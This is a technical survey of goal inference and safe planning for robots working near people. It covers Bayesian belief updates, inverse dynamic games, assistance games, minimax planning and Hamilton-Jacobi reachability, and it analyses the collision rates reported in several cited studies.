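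The calculation so far assumes that the worker's movement depends only on which bin they want. But a worker who wants the right bin might go around the arm from the left, and the robot could mistake this for a reach to the left bin. People may even change their goals. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023) reports a study in which 21 people and a robot picked goals in the same game. Participants said they changed their goals more around a "naive" robot than around robots designed to react to them or anticipate them.

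A *dynamic game* is a model of several players who move over time, each with a cost that depends on what the others do. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own plan. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two problems. The forward problem is to calculate how the players will move, given their objectives. The inverse problem is to find objectives that would make the players' past movements an equilibrium. Methods for inferring one person's objective in isolation don't generally solve the inverse problem, because each player's best movement depends on everyone else's.

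*Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated highway to test a method that models the interaction between drivers as a game. One car follows another in a single lane, and an observer tries to infer the rear driver's preferred speed. If the front car is faster, the rear driver travels at their preferred speed, and the observer's belief becomes narrow and accurate. If the front car is slower, the rear driver has to brake whatever speed they prefer. A method that ignored the interaction could conclude that this driver likes going slowly. The game-based method instead produced a wide belief with two peaks, close to its initial assumption, which is correct because a blocked driver's speed gives very little information about the speed they prefer.

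*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) presents a planner for simulated cars that infers other drivers' objectives while driving. The planner keeps a normal distribution over each driver's preferred speed, preferred lane and aggressiveness. At every step, it takes several guesses spread across that distribution, solves the game for each one and shifts the distribution towards the guesses that best predicted where the cars went. Within about a second, its prediction error fell from about 4 metres to nearly that of a planner given the true objectives. Aggressiveness was harder to infer than speed, and cars that stay far apart provide no evidence of how close their drivers are willing to get.

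One version of the planner also avoids a zone that covers most of the paths the other driver might take. In a demonstration, both cars had to get around an obstacle, and the human-driven car might cut in or yield. The robot slowed down while the zone covered both possibilities, and sped up once the other car's behaviour showed which it would do. Without the zone, the robot made the same inference but didn't slow down. A bell-shaped belief has a single peak, so it suits a preferred speed much better than a choice between two bins.

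Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, make the belief update fast enough to keep up with a robot's motor control. They also draw many sets of objectives from the belief, simulate the interaction for each, and fit an envelope around the resulting paths. With enough samples, they can guarantee with high confidence that a path generated by the belief has at most a chosen small probability of leaving the envelope. This guarantee protects a real person only as far as the belief describes that person correctly.

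### When the robot shares the person's objective

A worker and a robot arm building the same product mostly share an aim, unlike two drivers at a junction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on the person's objective, but the robot doesn't know that objective. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*. The robot should aim to satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them, so if someone wants coffee, its goal should be for that person to have coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

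Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies for the person and the robot in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about the objective. The robot can therefore ignore the rest of the history, which makes the problem much easier to solve, though still hard.

The model also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.51, someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that started with no information about $\theta$ would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, at almost no loss, a robot that interprets this signal correctly makes 50 of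 each, worth 50. This requires the person and the robot to interpret the signal in the same way, and the theory's best strategies assume that they have coordinated perfectly beforehand.

The same example shows that a shared objective doesn't prevent large losses. Suppose the robot believes there is a 60 percent chance that only paperclips have value ($\theta=1$) and a 40 percent chance that only staples do ($\theta=0$). Making 90 paperclips has an expected value of 54, while making 50 of each is always worth 50. A robot that maximises expected reward makes the paperclips and has a 40 percent chance of producing nothing the person wants. This is the same trade-off as between the fast plan and the cautious plan. An assistance game ensures that an injury the worker cares about counts in the robot's reward, but the robot still averages it with the other possible outcomes.

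### Collisions at a simulated junction

The most direct comparison of point estimates with full beliefs comes from Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper. In their test, a robot car approaches a junction while another car comes the other way. The other driver is equally likely to turn left across the robot's path or to go straight, and the robot doesn't know which. A program simulates all the other drivers by solving the same kind of game as the robot does, but with the true goals.

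To infer the goal, the robot uses a neural network trained on 560 simulated encounters. The training data doesn't include the drivers' true goals. The network learns to propose goals that reproduce the movements in the data when fed through a game solver, and it also learns how common the different goals are. While the robot is driving, the network takes the last 15 steps of both cars' movements and produces 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds, and the robot uses these samples as its belief about the goal.

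Liu and colleagues compared five planners, along with a reference planner that knew the true goal:

- The full-belief planner groups the samples into two clusters and minimises the robot's expected cost over both, using the contingency method of Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues.
- The most-probable-goal planner takes the single likeliest goal under the same belief and treats it as certain.
- The maximum-likelihood planner looks for the goal that best explains the movements, starting its search from a random point.
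- Another maximum-likelihood planner does the same but starts its search from a goal drawn from the learned distribution.
- The no-inference planner draws one goal from the learned distribution and never updates it.

A "collision" here means that the cars came closer together than they ever did with the reference planner. The reference planner therefore has a collision rate of zero by definition, and a collision need not involve contact.

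The researchers split the study's 1,500 trials by what happened with the reference planner. In the dangerous case, the driver turns left and passes through the junction before the robot, so the robot has to recognise the turn and yield. A wrong guess matters less if the driver turns left but the robot gets there first.

| Planner | Collisions, other car passes first | Collisions, robot arrives first |
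| --- | --- | --- |
| Full belief | 0.0 percent | 0.86 percent |
| Most probable goal | 0.78 percent | 2.24 percent |
| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.05 percent | 7.59 percent |
| Maximum likelihood, start from learned distribution | 16.28 percent | 6.03 percent |
| No inference | 17.83 percent | 7.59 percent |

In the dangerous case, the maximum-likelihood planners did hardly any better than the planner that never updated its guess. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, an extended version of the study. Before the other car starts to turn, a wide range of goals fits its movements about equally well, so the search for the most likely goal returns a more or less arbitrary answer. In their example, the robot inferred that the other car was going straight and drove confidently into the junction. It corrected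 its estimate when the car turned, but too late to avoid a collision.

Most of the improvement came from combining the movements with knowledge of how drivers usually behave, which cut the collision rate from about 17 percent to 0.78 percent even with a point estimate. Keeping the full belief removed the remaining collisions, but that improvement is much less certain. The percentages match counts out of 129 trials, so 0.78 percent would be a single collision, and no collisions in 129 trials is also compatible with a true rate of over 2 percent. The evidence for the full belief is somewhat better when the robot arrives first, where the rates correspond to 5 collisions in 580 trials with the full belief and 13 with the point estimate.

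### What the costs showed

Liu and colleagues plotted the robot's costs relative to the reference planner but did not report means. When the other car passed first, both planners that used the learned belief had low costs, and Jain and colleagues add that the full-belief planner had slightly higher costs in return for its extra safety. When the robot arrived first, the full-belief planner was safer and more efficient. The planner that acted on the most probable goal was overconfident, and sometimes both cars accelerated into the junction and then had to brake. When the other driver went straight, the planner that acted on the most probable goal was the most efficient, while the full-belief planner had several high-cost trials because it had prepared for a left turn that did not happen.

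*Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) simulated a car joining a busy road, with 100 trials for each level of traffic. Two of its planners inferred the other drivers' objectives by maximum likelihood, but only one took into account limits such as lane boundaries and minimum distances when doing so. With seven cars on the road, the planner that included the limits had a mean cost of 1.60 (standard error 1.19) and the other had a mean cost of 3.11 (standard error 1.72), so the means were statistically indistinguishable. The planner that included the limits had one collision, compared with seven for the other.

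In the three-car tests, a simple planner that expected every other car to hold its current speed had a mean cost of 1.50, slightly better than the 1.85 of the inferring planner that left out the limits. But the simple planner had 28 collisions and the inferring planner had none, so someone choosing by mean cost could easily have picked the less safe planner. In a separate test where one robot tracked another, the researchers removed every run with a collision before comparing costs. This removed 13 of 100 runs for the simple planner and two for each of the others, so the cost comparison left out the worst outcomes.

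### Adding a picture of the other car

Jain and colleagues also tested whether a camera image could help before the other car had moved enough to reveal its goal. They used a more realistic driving simulator and ran each version of the full-belief planner 500 times. In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, as a stand-in for turn signals. When a left-turning car passed first, the planner that used only movements had a collision rate of 1.57 percent, and the planner that also used the image had no collisions.

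In another test, the other vehicle was either a truck, which a height limit prevented from turning left, or a car, which could turn left or go straight. For left-turning cars, the collision rates were 0.58 percent with the image and 1.73 percent without it. That difference amounts to only a few trials, and it is a little surprising, since seeing a car doesn't reveal which way it will go. The benefit was clearer with trucks. The robot with the image steered less because it could infer at once that the truck would go straight.

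Robots that kept a full belief also failed in some of these tests. In one encounter, the robot that saw only movements was rightly uncertain at first, but by the time its belief settled on a left turn, it had committed to passing, so it had to brake hard. Jain and colleagues marked the fifth percentile of the minimum distance and the 95th percentile of the cost in their plots, which give more information about bad outcomes than a mean would.

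These collision rates should not be read as predictions, mainly because the simulated drivers followed the robot's own model of driver behavior and their goals came from the same distribution as the training data. Real drivers would violate both assumptions, and a robot can be very confident in a belief even when the model behind it is wrong.

### Studies with people

In 2016, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues ran an early test of whether inference helps with real people, though the robots existed only on a screen. They analysed data from 196 people recruited online, each of whom moved a cartoon figure between tasks with a virtual robot as partner. Some tasks needed both partners, and either could do the rest alone. A fixed robot kept to its original plan unless that became impossible, a reactive robot replanned when the person reached a task, and a predictive robot replanned while the person was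 still moving. The predictive robot inferred the person's goal from the figure's curved path for half the participants and was given the goal for the other half.

The robot that inferred the goal was wrong about it roughly 27 percent of the time, but teams still finished 0.47 seconds faster on average than with the reactive robot. With perfect knowledge of the goal, the gain was 0.69 seconds. People also preferred the predictive robots. So fairly poor inference can still improve the average, at least when mistakes do little harm and the robot can correct them quickly.

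The worst possible outcome in this experiment was both partners going for the same task. This happened 18.1 percent of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6 percent with the reactive one, 8.6 percent with the one that inferred the person's goal and 1.5 percent with the one that was given it. As at the bench, inference made conflicts less frequent but did not eliminate them. The experiment can't show what would happen if a conflict meant the robot's arm hitting a person.

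*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) comes closer, because people shared a workspace with a physical robot and the researchers measured the distance between them. One method predicted the person's goal until it was 50 percent confident, then chose a different goal for the robot and stopped observing the person. Another kept updating its belief and replanned whenever the person's goal seemed to change. Any distance under 8 centimetres counted as a collision. The method that kept updating had no collisions, while the method that committed early spent an average of 0.4 percent of trial time in collision. This supports planning with a continually updated belief, although the experiment can't separate the benefit of the belief from the benefit of continuing to observe the person.

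The 2023 study in which people reported changing their goals also recorded 13 collisions in 37,800 time steps, which the researchers express as a safety probability of 99.96 percent. This rate per time step makes collisions look very rare because each step lasted only a tenth of a second. Over the 63 minutes of interaction, there was a collision about every five minutes.

Ratings of how safe people feel may not reflect how close a robot comes to them. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) compared ways of assigning tasks to a person and a robot, which is a different problem from inferring a goal. The person and robot were less than 0.4 metres apart in 15.95 percent of measurements with a baseline planner and 0.85 percent with the best new method. Participants noticed differences in how close the robot came, but their ratings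 of how safe they felt did not differ significantly between the methods.

Many studies still report only averages. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports the mean and standard error of each measure for ten participants who worked with each of four systems six times. This gives at most 60 runs per system. A system with the 0.5 percent collision rate of the bench example would average 0.3 collisions in 60 runs, so there would most likely be none. The researchers also excluded trials in which participants departed from the set procedure, such as by doing an unrelated task with their hands. This is reasonable for comparing average performance, but it removes some of the behaviour most likely to confuse a robot trying to infer a goal.

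## When the inference is wrong

The robot arm at the bench avoids most collisions because it reads the start of the worker's reach correctly 90 percent of the time, whichever bin the worker wants. Suppose that accuracy holds only for bin A. Workers heading for bin B often have to start left to get around a fixture, so the robot reads them correctly only half the time. The robot still assumes 90 percent for both bins and takes the fast plan only after an A reading.

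| | What the robot expects | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cost | 11.15 | 12.85 |
| Chance of the 100 loss | 0.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | 23.5 | 57.5 |
| Readings that are correct | 90 percent | 88 percent |

The robot hits the worker five times as often as its model predicts, but its mean cost is still well below the 14.5 and 15 of the two plans without inference. Overall accuracy hardly changes because 95 percent of reaches go to bin A. An engineer who monitored only mean cost and overall accuracy would probably miss the problem. The mean cost would exceed that of always using the fast plan only if the robot misread more than about 89 percent of the reaches for B.

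A robot that minimised expected cost would make the same choices even if it knew the true accuracy. After an A reading, the robot believes the probability of B is 0.6 percent when it is actually 2.8 percent, but the fast plan has the lower expected cost at any probability below 5.6 percent. The error matters more if the designer has set a limit on collisions. With a limit of 1 percent, the robot would calculate a risk of 0.5 percent and go ahead, but it would hit someone in 2.5 percent of cycles. A safety filter that overrides dangerous movements could prevent some of these collisions, but it would not correct the robot's belief.

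### Objectives missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the objectives on the robot's list. If the worker is reaching for something that isn't on the list, such as a dropped screw, no movement can lead the robot to consider it. The robot may even become more certain of a wrong objective, because the update depends only on how well each listed objective explains a movement compared with the others. Suppose the worker's hand makes a movement that has a 1 percent chance of occurring if the worker wants bin A and a 0.1 percent chance if the worker wants bin B. A robot that was 95 percent sure of A becomes 99.5 percent sure, although neither objective explains the movement well.

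Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, address this by treating $\beta$, the Boltzmann model's measure of a person's consistency, as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone walking to a destination missing from the model appears irrational under it, so the robot should rely less on its predictions. The robot maintains a probability distribution over about ten values of $\beta$, updating it after every movement and gradually giving older evidence less weight.

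Suppose the robot at the bench expects the worker to reach left. It assigns a 50 percent probability to $\beta=2$, under which the worker would start left about 99 times in 100, and 50 percent to $\beta=0$, under which left and right are equally likely. If the worker then moves right once, the probability of $\beta=2$ falls to about 2 percent. The robot now predicts left and right almost equally for the next movement, so its planner has to keep clear of both.

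To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. The drone rejected any path with an estimated collision risk above 1 percent. The researchers compared the adaptive drone with two others, one whose confidence in its model was always high and one whose confidence was always low. In one test, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's model didn't include. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person.

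In another test, people walked to two destinations on the drone's list and then to a third that was not on it. All three drones had similar minimum distances from the person, but the one using the adaptive method finished several seconds sooner. The evidence that the method improves safety therefore comes from the test with the unknown obstacle, not from this one. The walks were recordings, so the people could not react to the drone. The 1 percent limit is less strict than it sounds because the planner estimates the risk of a whole path as the highest risk at any single moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on replanning to compensate.

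Lowering confidence works when a person's behaviour doesn't fit anything on the list. It would not help with the misread workers at the bench, because someone who starts left on the way to bin B looks just like someone heading for bin A.

### Misjudging what the person can do

The robot misreads those workers because its model of their options is wrong. Inferring a person's objective involves comparing what they did with what they could have done instead. If the fixture blocks the direct route to bin B, a worker who wants B must start left. A robot whose model omits the fixture treats the left start as a free choice, and therefore as evidence for A.

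Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, compare overestimating a person's options with underestimating them. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, and the person's best attempt spills three quarters of it. If the robot assumes the person could have produced any movement, including one that spills nothing, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. If it compares the attempt only with similar or simpler movements, most of which spill even more, it can infer that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

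Underestimating a person's options provably has a better worst case than overestimating them, assuming that people always choose the best option available to them. Under that assumption, each demonstration either rules an objective out or is fully consistent with it. If the robot's list of options is too long, it may include one that would have served the person's true objective better than what they did. The robot then rules out the true objective and may become certain of a wrong one. If the list is too short, what the person did is still the best option on it for their true objective, so the robot never rules that objective out. In the extreme case, the list contains only what the person did, which is then the best option for every objective, so the robot keeps its original belief.

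But learning nothing is safe only if the original belief leads to a safe plan. At the bench, a robot that learns nothing still gives bin B a probability of 5 percent. If it minimises expected cost, it always uses the fast plan and hits the worker in 5 percent of cycles, twice as often as the robot that misreads half of the reaches for B. These proofs address the worst case for the robot's belief, and a planner still has to turn that belief into a cautious action.

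A robot also can't wait for people to reveal their limits, because people who are trying to do well rarely show their worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone has two options and is fairly consistent ($\beta=5$), there is at most a 29 percent chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations. Their robot instead generates alternatives by making the person's joystick commands noisier, sparser or more constant. When ten people used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks they couldn't demonstrate properly, the robot inferred their objectives more accurately with this method than with a standard one that assumed they could do anything. This supports the approach for teaching, where the robot can study a finished demonstration, but a robot predicting a person's reach has only the start of one movement to work from.

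### Goals that change midway

The bench calculation also assumes that the worker wants the same bin throughout the reach. Suppose the robot takes several independent readings, each correct 90 percent of the time. After three leftward readings, the probability of bin B is below 0.01 percent. The worker then notices a fault in the piece and turns towards bin B. Without the earlier readings, one rightward reading would be enough for the robot to abandon the fast plan. It now needs four, because the first three only cancel the leftward ones.

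Letting old evidence fade makes the robot respond faster. In *When Shall I Be Empathetic?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) mix a little of the starting belief back in after each update, so that no possibility gets stuck at zero. If the robot at the bench mixed in 10 percent each time, it would need two rightward readings instead of four. But it would also throw away useful evidence about workers who don't change their minds.

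A robot can also look explicitly for a change of goal. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a robot cooks with a simulated person who switches recipes partway through. With 30 recipes, there are 870 possible switches. The robot keeps several guesses about which of the person's past actions are still relevant. If none fits any recipe, it concludes that the person has switched. It then looks for past actions that would also fit a new recipe, as chopped fruit can go in a parfait as well as a smoothie, and it starts with the most widely useful ones.

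The robot also tries to make the new goal easier to recognise by taking on steps that would help with many of the remaining recipes, leaving the person to do the steps that distinguish them. On average, it identified the new recipe sooner than a method that simply allowed for a chance that the person would switch recipes at each step, and the robot and person wasted fewer steps. This was also true when the simulated person had a 10 percent chance of making a mistake at each step.

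These results are hard to apply to a fast-moving arm. Ghose and colleagues report averages, and a wrong guess in the kitchen adds only some extra work. The robot knows every possible recipe, takes turns with the person and needs 2 to 5 seconds to choose an action, which is usually longer than a reach across a bench would take. It also can't detect that the person has switched goals until they do something that doesn't fit the old one. The only test with a physical robot was a demonstration in which one of the researchers played the cook.

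### When the person is also learning about the robot

Suppose a worker who is new to the robot reaches across its arm's path, wrongly expecting the arm to give way. Methods that model the interaction as a game often assume that each player already knows the other's objective. A robot that makes this assumption can't attribute the reach to the worker's false belief about the robot, so it wrongly infers that the worker doesn't mind being close to a moving arm.

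Chen and colleagues simulated two cars at a junction without signals, each with an aggressive or a cautious driver. In some runs, both drivers were cautious but each initially took the other to be aggressive, or both were aggressive but each initially took the other to be cautious. In these runs, the cars collided more often if each assumed that its own objective was known to the other. The assumption made little difference when the initial beliefs were correct.

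Soltanian and Zhang (2026), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, extend this idea with an algorithm called N-PACE. Suppose player $i$ has objective $\theta_i$ and estimates player $j$'s objective as $\hat\theta_j$. The usual method predicts $j$'s next action as

$$\pi_j(s;\hat\theta_j,\theta_i),$$

where $s$ is the current state and $\pi_j$ is the action that $j$ would choose if the two objectives were known. N-PACE instead predicts

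$$\pi_j(s;\hat\theta_j,\hat\theta_i),$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is player $i$'s estimate of what $j$ currently believes about $i$. After each step, $i$ compares its prediction with what $j$ did and corrects $\hat\theta_j$. It also updates $\hat\theta_i$ by working out what $j$ would have learned from $i$'s own action.

In the largest test of N-PACE, two simulated cars crossed a junction 300 times, with each car's aggressiveness chosen at random. Some versions of N-PACE also added a penalty for the second car's error about the first car's objective, which gave the first car a reason to move in ways that made its intentions clearer.

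| Planner | Collisions in 300 crossings | Mean time to cross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both objectives known | 0 | 1.497 s |
| Assumes the other car knows its objective | 13 | 1.593 s |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.599 s |
| N-PACE with weak signalling | 1 | 1.521 s |
| N-PACE with medium signalling | 0 | 1.499 s |
| N-PACE with strong signalling | 0 | 1.489 s |
| Minimax | 2 | 1.651 s |

The planner with 13 collisions and basic N-PACE had practically the same mean crossing time. The minimax planner, which guarded only against the worst value of the other driver's aggressiveness, was the slowest on average and still had two collisions. The planners with four collisions or fewer differ too little to be ranked reliably by safety. A drawback of signalling was that the cars accelerated and braked harder.

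N-PACE depends on knowing how the other player learns. In a separate test of merging traffic, it still found the right objectives when its assumption about the other car's starting estimate was off by up to 70 percent, but it began to fail with larger errors. Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that a person's way of learning may be unknown, and they didn't test the method with people. The signalling results are especially uncertain for a human partner, who may not notice a signal or may interpret it differently.

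### A ceiling on what one action can reveal

The robot can also fail when its list of goals is complete and the person acts perfectly rationally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third and the robot adds the fourth. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, while the low shape needs both at the side.

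Someone who wants the low shape has to place their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place theirs in either position, so the robot assumes that they choose the side half the time. Let $b$ be the robot's initial belief that the person wants the low shape. After a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1\times b}{1\times b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

The *inference ceiling* is the highest belief in the low shape that the robot can reach after one action. If $b=0.2$, the ceiling is one third, so the robot still considers the tall shape more likely. It acts on the more likely goal because building the wrong shape is equally bad either way. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot puts its own on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top, the robot concludes that they want the tall shape and completes it at the side, so a person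 who wants the low shape cannot prevent the wrong structure in that step.

The same is true for any $b$ below one third. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality. The limit arises because the only useful action for one goal is also a good action for the other.

The harm a ceiling does depends on how much evidence the robot needs before it changes its plan. At the bench, a collision is much worse than a delay, so the robot switches to the cautious plan once the probability of bin B exceeds 5.6 percent. With an initial belief of 5 percent, the same formula would give a ceiling of 9.5 percent, which is enough for the robot to switch. A planner that gives severe losses their full weight can therefore act safely without knowing what the person wants.

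Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot should interpret actions as deliberate signals. Their method, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response*, predicts how a robot using ordinary inference would respond to each action, allowing for occasional random errors, and then works out which action a person who understood this would choose. Someone who wants the tall shape slightly prefers the top, because that makes the predicted robot response more likely to be correct. Someone who wants the low shape prefers the side, because that gives them at least a small chance of getting it. A perfectly rational person acts on even a tiny preference, so the side means "low" and the top means "tall". The robot can therefore learn the goal from one action, whatever it believed before.

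Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this method gives the best possible result under two main conditions. Every goal must have its own signalling action, and using that action must not make the task harder. The proof also assumes a person who signals on purpose and is almost perfectly rational. When the robot's initial belief in the low shape is below one third, the preferences behind the signals can be extremely small, so slightly careless people would often miss them. They checked the method by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

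The signalling method could make more errors than ordinary inference with people who don't know they are supposed to signal. Suppose 20 percent of people want the low shape, and those who want the tall one choose the side or the top at random. A robot using ordinary inference builds the wrong shape for the 20 percent who want the low one. A robot using the signalling method builds the right shape for them, but the wrong one for half of the people who want the tall shape, which is 40 percent of everyone. With these numbers, the signalling method would make fewer errors overall only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape signalled deliberately.

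People might learn the convention after a few mistakes, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a more responsive robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. This argument is reasonable when the task involves building blocks, but weaker when the first mistake could injure someone.

### Guarantees over many rounds

If one action isn't enough, a robot might still learn to interpret its partner over a long series of interactions. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study this in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), where the person and the robot share a reward. In each of $T$ rounds, the person sees the current preference and acts, and the robot responds. The robot then sees the round's reward but not the preference.

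Their measure, *assistance regret*, compares the total reward with that of the best fixed pair of rules, chosen in hindsight. One rule tells the person how to act on each preference, and the other tells the robot how to respond to each action. Finding the best pair is computationally very hard, so they compare the learners with $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of that pair's reward. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

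Against this benchmark, their algorithms' total regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the partners agree on a code beforehand, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But this guarantee requires the sequence of preferences to be settled before the first round, so the preferences may change from round to round but not in response to what the partners do.

The guarantee fails if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the previous rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a game in which the robot earns a point only by naming the person's preference, and the person has one signal too few to distinguish all the preferences. With three preferences and two signals, a fixed code that omits the rarest preference is right at least two thirds of the time. But while the robot and the person are still learning a code, there is always some preference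 that they have at most an even chance of getting right. The adversary chooses that preference each round, so they score at least one sixth of a point per round less on average than the best fixed code, however long they play. With five or more preferences, they fall short of even the 63 percent benchmark.

Although a worker isn't an adversary, the fixed sequence is an imperfect description of one, because a part that the robot puts down badly may change what the worker needs next. The guarantee also limits only the total regret, not the largest loss in any one round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a regret of $T^{3/4}$ over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 points, where each round is worth at most one point. That could mean a small inefficiency in many rounds or complete failure in 1,000 of them.

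### When updating makes a worst-case guarantee weaker

More information normally helps a robot that minimises expected cost, if its probabilities are right. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) argues that it need not help a decision maker who has a set of possible probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. Updating on new information can widen the range of probabilities for an event, which is called *dilation*.

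Suppose the robot at the bench knows from good records that 5 percent of reaches go to bin B, but doesn't know how accurate its readings are. Before it takes a reading, it chooses the fast plan, whose mean cost is exactly 14.5. Then it gets an A reading. This reading might never occur when the worker wants B, or it might occur only then, so the probability of B could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The same is true after a B reading. Because the highest possible mean cost of the fast plan is now 100, the robot chooses the cautious plan, whose mean cost is 15, whatever the reading is. The robot would have done better on average by ignoring the reading.

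Whether this counts as harm depends on the criterion. The robot's guaranteed mean cost has risen by half a point, but it no longer hits anyone, and its worst possible cost has fallen from 100 to 15. Someone who cares mainly about collisions would welcome the update. The more general problem is inconsistency. A robot that chose its rule before the shift, to minimise its highest possible mean cost, would decide to ignore the readings, then abandon that rule as soon as it saw a reading.

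The example assumes that the robot knows nothing about how accurate the readings are, and even rough limits on their accuracy can solve the problem. Suppose the robot knows that it reads workers heading for A correctly 90 percent of the time, and those heading for B between 50 and 90 percent of the time. After an A reading, the probability of B is then between 0.6 and 2.8 percent, and the fast plan has the lower mean cost throughout that range. After a B reading, the probability of B is between 21 and 32 percent, and the cautious plan has the lower mean cost throughout. Using the readings gives a mean cost of at most 12.85, which is lower than the mean cost of ignoring them.

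To establish those limits, someone has to measure the accuracy separately for each bin. A thousand recorded reaches would include only about 50 to bin B. If the robot identified half of those correctly, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 7 percentage points.

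## Planning against the worst a person could do

A minimax planner requires only the range of movements the worker could physically make, not which bin the worker wants or how often the robot misreads a reach. Researchers usually treat the problem as a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and an imaginary adversary controls the person's movements. Workers don't try to get hit, but as Christie and Losey point out, a plan that is safe against such an adversary is also safe with anyone whose movements stay within the same range.

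### Who moves first

Let $x$ be the current state, $u$ the robot's sequence of actions, $w$ the person's sequence and $J(x,u,w)$ the total cost. Suppose the robot commits to its whole plan, and the adversary then chooses the response that costs most. The lowest cost the robot can guarantee is the *upper value* of the game:

$$\overline V(x)=\min_{u}\max_{w}J(x,u,w).$$

If the person commits first and the robot responds, the result is the *lower value*:

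$$\underline V(x)=\max_{w}\min_{u}J(x,u,w).$$

The robot never does worse by moving second, so the lower value cannot exceed the upper one. Suppose the arm at the bench could swing quickly across either half, with a cost of 100 if the worker's hand is in that half and 10 if it is in the other. The cautious plan still has a cost of 15. If the worker moves first, the arm can swing across the half without the hand, so the lower value is 10. If the arm commits first, the adversary sends the hand to whichever half the arm crosses. Either fast swing could then have a cost of 100, so the cautious plan is best and the upper value is 15. A planner that used the lower value would rely on seeing the worker's choice in advance.

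The two values are equal in some games, such as those where the cost is convex in the robot's actions and concave in the person's. Christie and Losey plan for the upper value because, they note, the costs and movements of real robots generally don't meet this condition. This choice is somewhat pessimistic, because a real robot can watch the person and change its plan partway through.

### Which states the robot can keep safe

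According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose a worker's hand can move 20 cm in a tenth of a second and a robot arm can withdraw 10 cm in the same time. The gap between them can then shrink by 10 cm every tenth of a second. If the arm needs three tenths of a second to get behind a guard, it must start with a gap of more than 30 cm. At 25 cm, the arm has not touched the worker, but there is no longer any guarantee that it can avoid contact.

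*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds all such states. The designer first defines a safety margin $g(x)$, which is negative when a failure has occurred. In the example, the margin is the gap between the hand and the arm. The calculation then finds $V(x)$, the smallest margin that the robot can guarantee from now on:

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{w}V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $u$ and $w$ are the actions for a single step, and $f$ gives the next state. The robot maximises the margin because a larger one is better, and the adversary minimises it. With three steps to go, $V$ is −5 at a gap of 25 cm and 5 at a gap of 35 cm. The states where $V$ is at least zero form the *safe set*. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) defines the opposite set, the *backward reachable tube*, as the states from which the adversary can force a failure within a given time, whatever the robot does.

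At each step, the adversary sees the robot's current action but not its later ones, and the robot can react at the next step. The guarantee therefore applies to a strategy that responds to the person, and it is less pessimistic than a guarantee for a plan fixed in advance.

The guarantee also depends on the limits the designer sets. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) restricts the guarantee to bounded disturbances. If the worker's hand could move 30 cm per step instead of 20, the arm would need a gap of more than 60 cm, and a robot that relied on a 35 cm gap could hit someone.

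The other difficulty is computation. The standard method divides the state space into a grid and calculates $V$ at every point. With 100 values for each number in the state, a five-number state needs 10 billion points and a seven-number state needs 100 trillion. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, puts the practical limit at seven numbers. An arm with seven joints already needs 14 for its joint angles and speeds, before adding any for the worker. Researchers can train a neural network to approximate $V$ for larger problems, but the network does not come with the guarantee.

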